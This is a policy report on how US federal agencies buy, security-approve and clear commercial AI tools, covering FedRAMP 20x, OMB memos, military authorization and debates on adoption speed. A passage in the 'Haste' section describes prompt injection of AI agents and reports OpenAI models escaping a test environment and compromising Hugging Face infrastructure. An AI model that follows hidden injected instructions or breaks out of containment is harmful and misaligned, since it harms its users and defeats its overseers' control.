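# Procurement, security approval and clearance delays in US government adoption of AI

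## The steps between an AI product and an official who can use it

US federal agencies get much of their AI from private companies. Their use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Before officials can use a commercial AI product for government work, their agency has to pay for it under a contract, a senior official has to accept the security risk of running it, and its users need training and, in some jobs, a security clearance.

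The approval lag is the time between a product's commercial release and the day officials in a given setting may lawfully use it. The same product can have a fairly short lag at a civilian agency and a much longer one on a secret military network.

Delay matters most for crisis tools, which are AI systems that help officials detect, understand, forecast or respond to an emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), for example, had one that analyzed aerial images after natural disasters to find damaged buildings, though the agency had retired it by February 2026. A fast AI emergency is a dangerous situation that advanced AI causes and that develops in days, weeks or a few months. If criminals obtained a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, and used it over three weeks to shut down computers at hospitals and water utilities in a dozen states, officials would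 have to work with the tools their agencies had already approved, plus any they could approve in that time.

A hypothetical product can illustrate what approval involves. A company sells a cloud service, built on a large language model, that reads incoming reports during an emergency and writes a short summary every hour. A duty officer at a civilian emergency agency wants to use it. Later, an officer at a military command who works on a secret network wants to use it too.

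### From the vendor to a civilian duty officer

The agency's program manager, who is responsible for getting the tool into service, first needs funds that the agency may lawfully spend on this kind of software, because Congress appropriates money for particular purposes and periods. The agency then needs a contract with the company. Only a contracting officer, an employee with written authority to commit the government, can sign it. That officer is responsible for making sure the purchase is legal and the price is fair, and usually follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts.

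Before awarding a contract, an agency defines what it needs, studies the market and asks for offers. It then evaluates them, negotiates and picks a supplier. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the Government Accountability Office that a new contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) can take two years. An agency can often move faster by placing an order under an existing contract, such as the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of catalogs with preapproved vendors and established prices. Some agencies can also use an other transaction agreement, which is mainly for prototypes and generally not subject to the FAR.

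The White House adds requirements through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose memoranda agencies must follow. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, directs agencies buying AI to bring in specialists from fields such as cybersecurity, privacy and law at the start, and to test the offered products before choosing one, as far as practicable. It also requires contract terms on data and intellectual property. Mistakes at this stage can cause problems much later. FEMA officials told GAO that they could not share the output of their damage-assessment tool with state and federal partners because the agency had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract.

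Because the summarizer runs in the vendor's cloud, it also goes through FedRAMP, the government-wide program that reviews the security of a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. According to FedRAMP's *Timeline*, Congress put the program into law in December 2022 for services that process unclassified information. An independent assessor tests the service and reports the results, and the vendor writes a plan for fixing any remaining weaknesses. On the older path, an agency's security official reviews this package and authorizes the service, and the agency then sponsors it for certification. The redesigned path, FedRAMP 20x, relies on automated evidence instead of long written packages and needs no agency sponsor. A successful service receives a certification class, from A (entry level) to D, which indicates how much security evidence agencies can expect and how often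 the vendor will update it.

FedRAMP's staff are responsible for the certification, but the emergency agency still needs an authorization to operate (ATO) to run the summarizer. An ATO is a senior official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a system in one agency or setting. FedRAMP (2026) requires agencies to complete the ATO process even when the cloud service has a certification. It also bars them from demanding extra evidence from the vendor unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need.

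The route to an ATO is the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory, developed. After some preparation, the agency does the following:

1. It categorizes the system by the sensitivity of the information in it.
2. It selects security controls, meaning safeguards such as encryption, access rules and logging.
3. It puts the controls in place.
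4. It has an assessor check them.
5. It sends the results to the authorizing official, who grants or refuses the ATO.
6. It monitors the system for as long as the system runs.

Much of this work concerns how the agency itself will set up and use the product. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* advises agencies to describe the job, the users and the information before they look at any vendor's package. For the summarizer, the agency might let duty officers load field reports but not medical records. It would connect the service to staff accounts, send activity logs to its security team, and test both. The resulting ATO covers that use, so another office that wants to use the same software with different data for a different purpose may need its own ATO.

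The authorizing official is a government employee. Contractors can do the assessment but cannot make the decision. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this official's responsibilities, mainly in the military. The official answers to the chief information officer for security and has no responsibility for budgets or speed of delivery, so is held accountable for a breach but not for a tool that arrives too late to help.

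A separate set of checks comes from OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes AI behind the safety-critical functions of emergency services. If managers send rescue crews to the locations the summary identifies, the summarizer is almost certainly high-impact, even if a person approves each dispatch. If the summary only helps an officer decide which reports to read first, the agency could conclude that the summarizer is not high-impact, but an official would have to explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, the executive who oversees its use of AI.

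For a high-impact use, the agency must test the tool before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone who was not involved in developing the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. OMB treats this signature as separate from the ATO, so the summarizer may need an ATO for the security of the system and a signature for the consequences of relying on its output. The Chief AI Officer can waive a particular requirement, for example if it would unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report each waiver to OMB. The OMB memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds requirements for the large language models that agencies acquire, except those under a free, open-source license.

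The duty officer handles unclassified reports and needs no security clearance for them, only the background check that comes with a federal job. But the offices that hold the reports still have to decide whether the summarizer may read them, and they are responsible for sharing them lawfully. If the reports contain names and addresses, the agency's senior privacy official also has a role in that decision, and M-25-22 calls for involving that official before the agency asks for offers.

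Training is the last step before the duty officer can use the system, though the agency should plan it much earlier. For high-impact AI, OMB requires periodic training specific to the system, so that operators can interpret its output and manage its risks. A general course on chatbots would not teach a duty officer what to do when the system's summary leaves out a collapsed bridge. Whoever runs the watch floor is responsible for putting trained people on shift.

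### From the civilian agency to a secret network

Little of this applies automatically to the military officer. FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, and neither M-25-21 nor M-25-22 applies to AI in a national security system, a legal category that includes classified military and intelligence systems. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have their own policies. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

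The military command needs its own money, a contract that covers classified work, and a suitable place to run the model. The Defense Department grades cloud environments by impact level (IL). IL5 is for sensitive unclassified data and IL6 is for secret data, while IL7 is a semi-official label for more highly classified data. A service approved only for IL5 cannot take the officer's secret reports, so the vendor, or a cloud company working with it, has to install the model in an IL6 environment with no connection to the public internet.

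People and company sites also need approval. A security clearance is a decision that a person or site may have access to classified information. For a personnel clearance, investigators look into someone's background and a government adjudicator judges whether to trust that person with secrets. For a facility clearance, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines the company, including its ownership and key managers. A start-up cannot apply for a facility clearance by itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it because it needs access for a particular piece of work. The military officer probably has a clearance already, but the engineers who would repair the summarizer may not, and clearing them can take months.

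Then the command needs an ATO. A cloud environment's existing approval does not cover everything put in it, though Carroll says program managers and vendors often assume it does. The authorizing official judges people, procedures and technology together, for one mission. Reciprocity lets one agency accept another's security assessment instead of repeating it. This can save work, but the receiving official still has to decide whether the earlier assessment fits. If the reports include raw intelligence categorized as sensitive compartmented information, the tool also needs an ATO from an official authorized by the intelligence community. The command can then connect the tool to its secret reports and train its staff.

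### Which steps have to wait

Law or policy requires some of the steps to happen in order, but agencies do others in order only out of habit. An agency with enough staff could do much of the work in parallel.

| Step | What it has to wait for | What can go on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Available funds and a defined need | FedRAMP review, planning for the ATO |
| FedRAMP certification | Security evidence from the vendor; on the older path, also an agency's ATO | Market research and contract talks |
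| Agency ATO | A configured system and test results | AI impact assessment, preparation of training |
| Risk acceptance for high-impact AI | Testing, impact assessment and independent review | Security assessment for the ATO |
| Facility clearance | A sponsor with classified work for the company | Development on unclassified systems |
| Personnel clearance | A job that requires access to secrets | Nearly everything that involves no secrets |
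| Connection to live data | The ATO and the data owners' consent | Trials with public or invented reports |
| Training of operators | A version close to the one they will use | Final security checks |

OMB memo M-25-22 requires an AI system to have an authorization to operate (ATO) before deployment. Before then, an agency may allow a short pilot with public or otherwise harmless information. For example, duty officers could try a call summarizer on old press releases about a hurricane, but not on that morning's calls.

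When contracting and security review run in parallel, a contracting officer can sign before anyone knows which controls the authorizing official will require. Carroll describes how these requirements then emerge during the review, forcing the parties to amend the contract and move money from features to compliance. A new contract, a first ATO and a clearance each tend to take months, or years in bad cases, while training someone to use the AI product takes hours or days.

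### When the vendor releases a new model

Each of these approvals is based on evidence about a particular system. Suppose the vendor replaces the summarizer's model with a newer one. The screen looks the same to the duty officer, but the new model may drop details that the old one kept, and the agency's earlier test results no longer describe how the summarizer behaves. The change may also send reports through a service that nobody has assessed.

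When a vendor changes an approved AI service, the amount of new review depends on the type of change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) treats adding a model as an "adaptive" change if it does not expose federal data to new services. The vendor can make the change first and notify its customers within about two weeks of finishing. A new AI capability that affects federal data differently, for instance because the vendor will train on the data, is "transformative", and the vendor must give notice about six weeks before it starts. A move to another certification class requires a new assessment.

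Even after a vendor notifies customers of a change, the agency's authorizing official still has to consider whether the changed service fits the risk that the ATO accepted. Under M-25-21, an update can also count as a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations or training would mislead people, and OMB requires agencies to plan for reassessment in that case. In M-25-22, OMB encourages agencies to use contracts that make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old one if the new one falls short.

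Military program managers have less guidance. They may have to resubmit a significant change to the authorizing official, but Carroll finds that the rules do not define "significant" precisely. A manager can install the update and risk a dispute, or hold it back for months until the official's staff have time to review it. Someone also has to bring each new version into the isolated secret environment and install it, so the military officer may still be reading summaries from a model that the civilian duty officer stopped using long before.

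## Four views of what the delays mean

Most people who study the subject agree that federal agencies have been slow to adopt AI, but they disagree about what the delays mean. Some researchers fear the delays will leave the government unable to deal with an emergency. The officials who run the approval programs reply that they are already removing the delays. Critics of those reforms worry more about agencies adopting AI too hastily. Other observers think agencies' skills, budgets and data matter more than approvals do. Some people hold more than one of these views.

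### Slow adoption could leave the government unable to respond

Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives the fullest statement of this fear in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025). It argues that agencies have to build up their use of AI before a crisis because they will not have time during one.

The argument starts from the claim that agencies adopt new technology slowly and will continue to do so. They have old computer systems, complicated procurement, heavy legal requirements and too few technical staff. AI also depends on well-organized data, but many government records are sensitive, subject to conflicting rules or still on paper. Officials take a personal risk when they try something new and gain little if it works. Even with faster purchasing, an agency would still have to train staff, hire and vet experts, and alter complex systems.

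Problems caused by AI may arrive quickly. Officials might suddenly need tools to check whether a new model is safe, block cyberattacks, or supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human help. Forethought says that if the government cannot keep up, the results could include pandemics, war between great powers, and people losing control to advanced AI.

Forethought also expects the government to fall further behind. Suppose agencies always trail the best commercial tools by the same length of time. If capability rises by the same amount every month, the gap in capability stays the same, but if the monthly gains keep growing, the gap widens. For example, if capability doubles every year on some scale and agencies are one year behind, they have tools that score 1 when companies have tools that score 2. Three years later the scores are 8 and 16, so the gap has grown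 from 1 to 8.

In that example, agencies still have half the market's capability, as they did at the start. Their share falls only if the doubling time shrinks or the lag lengthens. How much either kind of gap matters depends on the emergency. A year-old model can probably still summarize reports of a flood, but it may miss software flaws that an attacker with the newest model can find.

Forethought gives another reason to expect a wider gap. Companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience, which help them use the next generation. Forethought says the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled, if the government took more direct control of AI development, or if adoption became a top national priority.

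On this view, an agency that holds back today may also end up taking the same risks later, in worse conditions. After a conspicuous failure, leaders may demand that agencies automate at once, and agencies may then cut corners on security and testing. By then there may be fewer AI companies to choose from, which would weaken the government's bargaining position, and the models may be more autonomous and so more dangerous to deploy without testing.

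Forethought does not conclude that agencies should simply go faster. It thinks that hasty adoption could let outsiders subvert government systems, put unreliable AI in charge of dangerous tasks or speed up an arms race. It prefers measures that help with both speed and safety:

- Agencies should fast-track products that another agency has already vetted, use standard contract terms and make more use of other transaction agreements.
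- They should hire technical staff and modernize their data systems.
- They should concentrate on a few strong safeguards that staff can still follow in a crisis, and build their own capacity to test models.
- They should plan for failures of the AI itself, with backup systems and people who can take over.

It would prioritize agencies central to AI security, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, along with the National Security Council and the departments responsible for critical infrastructure.

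Forethought also plans for two scenarios in which none of this happens. In one, which it calls state capacity collapse, the federal government becomes largely ineffective. Its suggestions for that case include independent auditors of AI companies, institutions in other countries, and direct work with the companies on safety. In the other, the government ignores AI for years and then adopts it in a rush after a shock. For that case, Forethought proposes standby teams of experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, ready-made tools for monitoring and testing, and continuous vetting of AI products by people outside government.

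However, an agency that wanted to use a tool prepared by outsiders would still need several levels of approval, a contract and trained staff during the crisis, and getting them could take as long as building its own tool. The emergency summarizer's vendor could have the software and its security evidence ready in advance, but only the agency could connect it to staff accounts or accept the risk of running it. Outside preparation is more useful when the agency has nothing to install, as with a test report on a commercial model, which an official can read the same afternoon.

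Some people are concerned about slow adoption for reasons other than AI catastrophes. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, also concludes that the federal government is not fully prepared. The main risk it describes is that the government will fall behind companies and foreign rivals, and it warns that a delay of even a few months can make an AI purchase obsolete.

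### Reformers are already removing the delays

The officials in charge of the reforms agree with much of this diagnosis, but they think fixes are under way. On the civilian side, they point to FedRAMP 20x. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity recently became the first to reach Class C under the full new rules, and that nearly 100 other products had begun the process. FedRAMP's staff want agencies to be able to choose among thousands of cloud services, including many they could never use before.

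Reformers argue that faster approval need not weaken security. A written package describes a service only as it was on the day it was assessed, whereas automated evidence can reveal a weakness that appears a month later. Some vendors had complained that they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that the director, Pete Waterman, thinks companies that cannot fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies.

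The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, is also trying to speed up procurement. Its OneGov program negotiates software prices centrally so that agencies do not each have to negotiate the same contract. Agencies can experiment with AI on a shared platform, USAi. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) credits such shared services with easing the load, especially on smaller agencies.

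Pentagon leaders have made the most forceful case against delay. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department would treat barriers to data sharing, authorization, testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The reasoning is that lacking a useful tool can also endanger a commander, so officials should weigh the harm from delay alongside the harm from a security breach. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy also calls for deploying new frontier models within 30 days of their release. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* reports that participants in a Harvard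 discussion thought the plan was clear about who had to do what.

In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its roughly 3 million personnel. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). That is more than half of its intended users in about seven months, though the figure doesn't show how many rely on it for important work.

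The Army hopes to go faster still. In October 2026 it opened Project Gatekeeper, which lets vendors test their code against the Army's security standards before they compete for a contract. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to be able to log in, submit code and learn "within minutes" that it has passed. Another Army official, David Wright, said the aim was to give vendors quicker feedback without lowering the requirements.

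Chiulli was describing a goal, and the check covers only the code, which is part of what an authorizing official has to judge. Elsewhere, the reforms have taken longer than their names suggest. Will notes that, by FedRAMP's own account, more than 17 months passed between the announcement of 20x and the first Class A certification. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT joined the tools approved for unclassified military work at the end of August 2026, after months of security testing. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, ordered first demonstrations of its priority AI projects within six months. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) found in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department had missed that deadline and had made no statement about the projects' progress.

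Setting up a new process takes time that later applicants will not have to spend again, so the first cases may be a poor guide to later ones. It is too early to tell whether the reformers are right about this.

### Haste is the greater danger

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the Pentagon's barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the department removed them without adding enough testers, trained staff and lawyers. The military's older AI systems did one task and stayed the same, so it made sense to test them once and use them for years. A general-purpose model does many tasks and keeps changing, so it needs more testing. A 30-day deadline leaves little time to find out where a new model fails.

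Operators who do not know a model's weaknesses can make two opposite mistakes. They may trust confident, precise-looking output too much, which researchers call automation bias, or they may stop using the tool after one bad failure. For example, a duty officer whose summarizer missed a collapsed bridge may go back to reading every report by hand, in which case the agency has taken the risk of fast deployment without getting the benefit.

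Kane and Chaudhry point out that in May 2026 the department went from one authorized supplier of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. They also criticize the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, which makes assurance (confidence that a system is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars but names no office to provide it and directs no funding to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes firmer measures in the same policy, under which the government tests models itself and writes assurance into its contracts. Such contract terms protect the government only if it has people who can check whether vendors have met them.

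AI agents add a security problem that older software did not have. Attackers can hide instructions in an ordinary email or web page, and an agent that reads it may follow them. The America First Policy Institute, though it wants faster adoption, cites research in which hijacked agents ran unauthorized code and stole files. An emergency tool has to read messages from strangers when attackers have most to gain from misleading its users. The models themselves can also be dangerous. SC Media reports that in the incident that led to Waterman's warning, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a fast AI emergency involved such a model, connecting a barely tested AI system to government networks could make the emergency worse.

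Critics of Forethought's 2025 paper argue that once agencies depend on a few AI companies, officials may hesitate to regulate them, because strict rules would disrupt the government's own work. They add that government contracts bring those companies revenue, which could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Some doubt that a lack of AI tools prevents good regulation, and blame a lack of political will instead. Critics also say the paper offers no real evidence that adopting AI gradually is safer than rushing to adopt it later.

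Some of these criticisms have fair replies. Federal contracts are a small part of the AI market, so they probably have little effect on the pace of development. A government without AI expertise may depend on the companies even more, since it has to take their word about what their models can do. And political will is not enough if officials cannot tell whether a company is breaking the rules. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Agencies plausibly learn from early, low-stakes use, but the paper supports this claim only with reasoning, not with cases where one agency adopted a technology slowly and another rushed.

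Forethought has since published work with a more cautious emphasis. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) raises the concern that governments will use powerful AI for surveillance, policing and war without enough oversight. Leaders have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse or stall when an order is plainly unlawful. In 2024, for example, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. If AI systems replace such people, a leader could abuse power with much less resistance.

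The article proposes that agencies keep full logs of their AI use, that software flag suspicious activity to courts or congressional committees, and that GAO get more capacity to audit AI in national security. It concedes that some of its proposals may slow adoption, and favors those that add real protection with little delay.

This argument supports long approvals less than it may seem to. A security review delays every user, whether or not they plan to abuse the tool, and does little to stop an official from giving the tool an unlawful task once the ATO is in place. Logs, audits and limits on use address that problem directly, and most can work even if approval is quick. So someone could consistently accept both Forethought publications and want agencies to get AI sooner but with closer oversight.

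### Skills, caution, budgets and data hold agencies back more

People who hold this view think approvals get too much attention. The Brookings study draws on agencies' own lists of their AI uses and on interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies. Civilian agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Most of that growth came before FedRAMP 20x had produced many results, so the old process cannot have blocked adoption entirely. Part of the increase, however, reflects clearer reporting instructions. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were still pilots or not yet in operation.

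Agencies under broadly the same rules also differ greatly in how many uses of AI they report. In 2025 large agencies reported an average of 211 each, and small ones five. Large agencies have more work to automate, but Brookings suspects they also have more people and money to spare for experiments. AI specialists are scarce throughout the government, and fewer than 3% of the technical jobs it has advertised since 2016 explicitly mentioned AI.

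In the interviews, technologists who had turned a pilot into a widely used system stressed that a supervisor had explicitly allowed them to experiment. Where leaders did not understand the technology, or had more urgent uses for their money, even talented staff could fall back on conventional methods. White House orders under both Biden and Trump helped by giving staff a justification for trying something new. Faster certification would not help an official whose boss is too cautious to adopt a system before others do.

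Agencies begin planning a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do and what it will cost. Planning for the year that begins in October 2027, for example, started around April 2026. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology, is more flexible, but its application process is demanding and agencies generally have to repay the money. The law divides Pentagon funds among research, procurement and maintenance, while AI products need all three at once. The America First Policy Institute says this mismatch routinely delays software purchases for months.

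Some of the shortages are physical. In 2025 US Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 advanced AI chips for classified work, and its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the department with as much AI computing power on classified networks. Commercial data centers at the time had tens of thousands of the same chips. A lack of usable data can be just as limiting. An agency could buy and authorize the summarizer in a week and still get nothing from it if the field reports were on paper or in an old system that could not export them.

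Paperwork may still matter. Brookings lists FedRAMP, the ATO process and the FAR among the barriers people reported, because all of them suit software that seldom changes. The causes are also hard to separate. A shortage of security staff can lengthen the queue for an ATO, and a cautious official can ask for another round of documents. But agencies sometimes go ahead without all the paperwork. More than 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. This fits the view that paperwork is not the main obstacle, but it will alarm anyone who thinks the checks protect the public.

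### Questions of fact that divide the views

Much of this dispute is about facts, such as how long each step now takes, though people who weigh speed and safety differently may never agree. If a typical product goes from release to lawful use in a few weeks, Forethought's 2025 argument is much weaker. The steps have to be measured separately, because a reform shortens the total only if it speeds up the step that everyone is waiting for. Suppose a contract takes twelve months and a security review done at the same time takes six. Cutting the review to one month would not make the tool available any sooner. If getting money, staff or data usually takes longest, better approval software will help less than its supporters expect.

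People also disagree about whether scrutiny makes services more secure. Long reviews are worth the wait if assessors find serious flaws and vendors fix them. But if assessors mostly check documents, and insecure services pass anyway, the delay gives agencies little protection. Automated checks also have to be shown to improve security. They can monitor a service every day, but only for the weaknesses they are programmed to detect.

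It also matters which steps officials can skip in an emergency. If an agency can lawfully start using a new tool within days, it has less need to approve everything beforehand, and careless choices become a more pressing danger. But officials cannot waive the practical work, such as connecting the tool to the agency's data or teaching a night shift to use it.

Finally, the views depend on how much warning agencies would get. With a year's notice, an agency could probably get a crisis tool through a fairly ordinary process. With three weeks, it would have to rely mostly on what it already had. Some national security offices may get a little notice because, according to Forethought, a recent executive order lets parts of the government use new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners can. If testers found a dangerous ability in that time, they could alert other agencies before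 the model spread. An agency could use those weeks to train staff on a tool it had already approved, but probably not to buy and authorize a new one.

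## How far FedRAMP reform has shortened the review of cloud AI services

### The old path and its backlog

FedRAMP's older certification path, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of the government's catalog of security controls. A vendor on this path must first find an agency to sponsor it, then write a package explaining, control by control, how its service protects federal data. After the independent assessment and the sponsor's ATO, FedRAMP's staff review the package again before listing the service on a public marketplace, where other agencies can find it and reuse the evidence.

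New vendors often had trouble finding a sponsor, because a sponsor has to spend staff time on a review that other agencies also benefit from. FedRAMP (2025) quotes the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, which said in 2024 that many agencies struggled to sponsor even one new service a year and that several sponsored none. A sponsor could also shut down. OpenAI had approached the US Agency for International Development, its first enterprise customer, for help with FedRAMP, but the Trump administration mostly closed the agency in early 2025, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*.

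Vendors that found a sponsor then faced a long queue. FedRAMP (2025) reports that by mid-2024 it had authorized fewer than 350 cloud services in ten years, and more than 75 services that agencies had already approved were waiting for final review. It had completed fewer than 50 reviews a year over the previous five years, so a service at the back of the queue could expect to wait about a year and a half (75 ÷ 50). This fits FedRAMP's statement that final reviews were taking more than a year and sometimes almost two. A newcomer could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

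Vendors also had to wait for approval before making a significant change to a service. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in 2023 that this took four to twelve months. AI companies often release a new model within that time, so an agency could receive a model just as the vendor was replacing it.

### How FedRAMP 20x works

In July 2024 OMB replaced FedRAMP's entire policy with memorandum M-24-15. OMB told FedRAMP to open new paths to approval, automate the process and expand the marketplace to many thousands of commercial services. It also wanted vendors to be free to update approved services without advance approval of each change. In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced 20x to carry out these changes.

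On the 20x path, Key Security Indicators replace most of the written descriptions. Each indicator is a security outcome that the vendor must demonstrate with evidence from the running service. For example, a Rev5 package might state in a paragraph that every administrator logs in with a physical security key. A 20x vendor might instead run a daily program that checks every administrator's account and records any without a key. For Class C, the vendor must check each indicator by at least two automated methods, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). The results are machine-readable, so FedRAMP and agencies can examine them with software.

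An independent assessor still takes part, but has to judge whether the vendor's automated checks work instead of going through a list of controls. This can mean reading the code for those checks. FedRAMP's staff then decide on the certification themselves, so the vendor doesn't need an agency sponsor.

Class A is the easiest class to enter. According to FedRAMP (2026), a vendor can apply with a SOC 2 Type II audit report, which many software companies already commission for their business customers. Once a federal customer is using the service, the vendor has 12 months to start moving to a higher class. The emergency agency in the summarizer example might need a higher class from the start, because disaster reports with victims' names and addresses could well count as controlled unclassified information. Class C, which corresponds to the old moderate level, covers that information.

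### What the five-week figure measures

In the summer of 2025 GSA announced that it had reduced "the time for authorizations to approximately five weeks", from more than a year on average, and credited 20x. That figure covers only the last stage of the old path. FedRAMP's update that July gave a typical review time of under five weeks for packages from services that agencies had already authorized. This review began after the vendor had found a sponsor, written its package, passed the assessment and obtained an ATO. If the whole path took two to three years, cutting the final review from about a year to five weeks would still leave roughly one to two years.

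The 20x path cannot explain most of the improvement either, because it had produced only four authorizations by the end of July, compared with 114 on the old path. FedRAMP had moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Its board had also let reviewers focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, rather than try to eliminate all risk themselves, as they had before. FedRAMP had completed reviews of more than 100 services in six months and had fewer than 15 waiting. At that pace, a new package waits about four weeks, consistent with GSA's figure.

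In a December letter, FedRAMP's director, Waterman, told the program's board that reviews on the old path were still taking less than 30 days (FedRAMP, 2025). The wait would grow again if submissions arrived faster than staff could review them, and FedRAMP has called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk.

FedRAMP completed a record 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025, 131 through the old path and 13 through 20x. Nearly 90 services were already in the backlog when the year began, so the record partly reflects work vendors and agencies did in earlier years.

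### What the 20x pilots achieved

FedRAMP first tried 20x on services at the low impact level. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions between May 30 and August 18, 2025. The first four vendors had their certifications by late July, so each waited less than two months. But more vendors took part than FedRAMP had expected, and by the end of September it had reviewed only 13 of the 26. Then the government shut down from October 1 to November 13, and FedRAMP could not meet vendors to continue the reviews. The largest group of submissions was software for managing security compliance, so much of this early effort went to products that an emergency office would not use in its own work.

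Phase 2 extended the trial to the moderate level and started late, on November 18, because of the shutdown. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions, granted the first approvals on March 6, 2026, and had granted six more by April 27. Phase 2 admitted only vendors that had passed Phase 1, AI companies with priority, and providers of a few critical services such as compliance tools. An ordinary vendor without that experience or support would probably take longer.

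In June 2026 FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which opened 20x to vendors generally. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gave August 3 as the opening date for Class A applications and August 31 for Classes B and C. The opening was about five months late, since the program had expected in autumn 2025 to open the path by the end of March 2026.

Perplexity received full Class C certification, the first under these rules, on October 28, 2026, 58 days after FedRAMP began accepting applications for that class. This is the best evidence so far that a well-prepared vendor can get through the new review in less than two months. But Perplexity had held a pilot certification since February 1, at first in Class B, and probably had much of its evidence ready. A company starting from nothing would also need time to build the automated checks and hire an assessor.

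### The priority track for chatbots

In August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, a body of agencies' technology chiefs, asked FedRAMP to review AI chatbots ahead of other products. The program agreed. FedRAMP (2025) limits this priority to conversational AI for "routine and repeated use by federal workers", and sets five further conditions:

- The service has features that large organizations need, such as single sign-on, control over what each user may do, and real-time usage statistics.
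- It keeps customers' data separate, and anything a model learns from the data stays in the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five major agencies want it, or the council has specifically recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it from GSA's catalogs (the Federal Supply Schedule, also called the Multiple Award Schedule).
- The vendor can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

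GSA acknowledged that this work would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

ChatGPT Enterprise became the first prioritized service on September 2, 2025, and OpenAI planned to finish by early November. FedRAMP's marketplace dates the certification to January 9, 2026, 129 days after the service was prioritized. Excluding the 43-day government shutdown, the process took nearly three months. OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the moderate level on April 27, nearly eight months after the service received priority.

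A specialized crisis tool would have little chance of using this track. The summarizer is not a general chatbot for everyday use, and a new product that agencies want only because of an emergency would probably not yet be in GSA's catalog or have requests from five major agencies. The track is more useful for emergencies indirectly, because it puts general-purpose chatbots into agencies beforehand. Officials can then use them for some of the crisis work, such as summarizing reports that a duty officer uploads.

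### How long GPT-5.6 took to reach federal staff

A certified service can add new models much faster than a vendor can get a new service certified. One example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a family of three models. Sol is the most powerful, Luna is the fastest, and Terra falls between them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, first limited access to organizations the government had approved. The later dates come from Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) and *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an announcement by Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

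| Who could use GPT-5.6 | Date in 2026 | Time from public release |
|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | Late June | About two weeks before |
| General public | July 9 | None |
| Federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise | July 10 | 1 day |
| Staff of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Late July | Two to three weeks |
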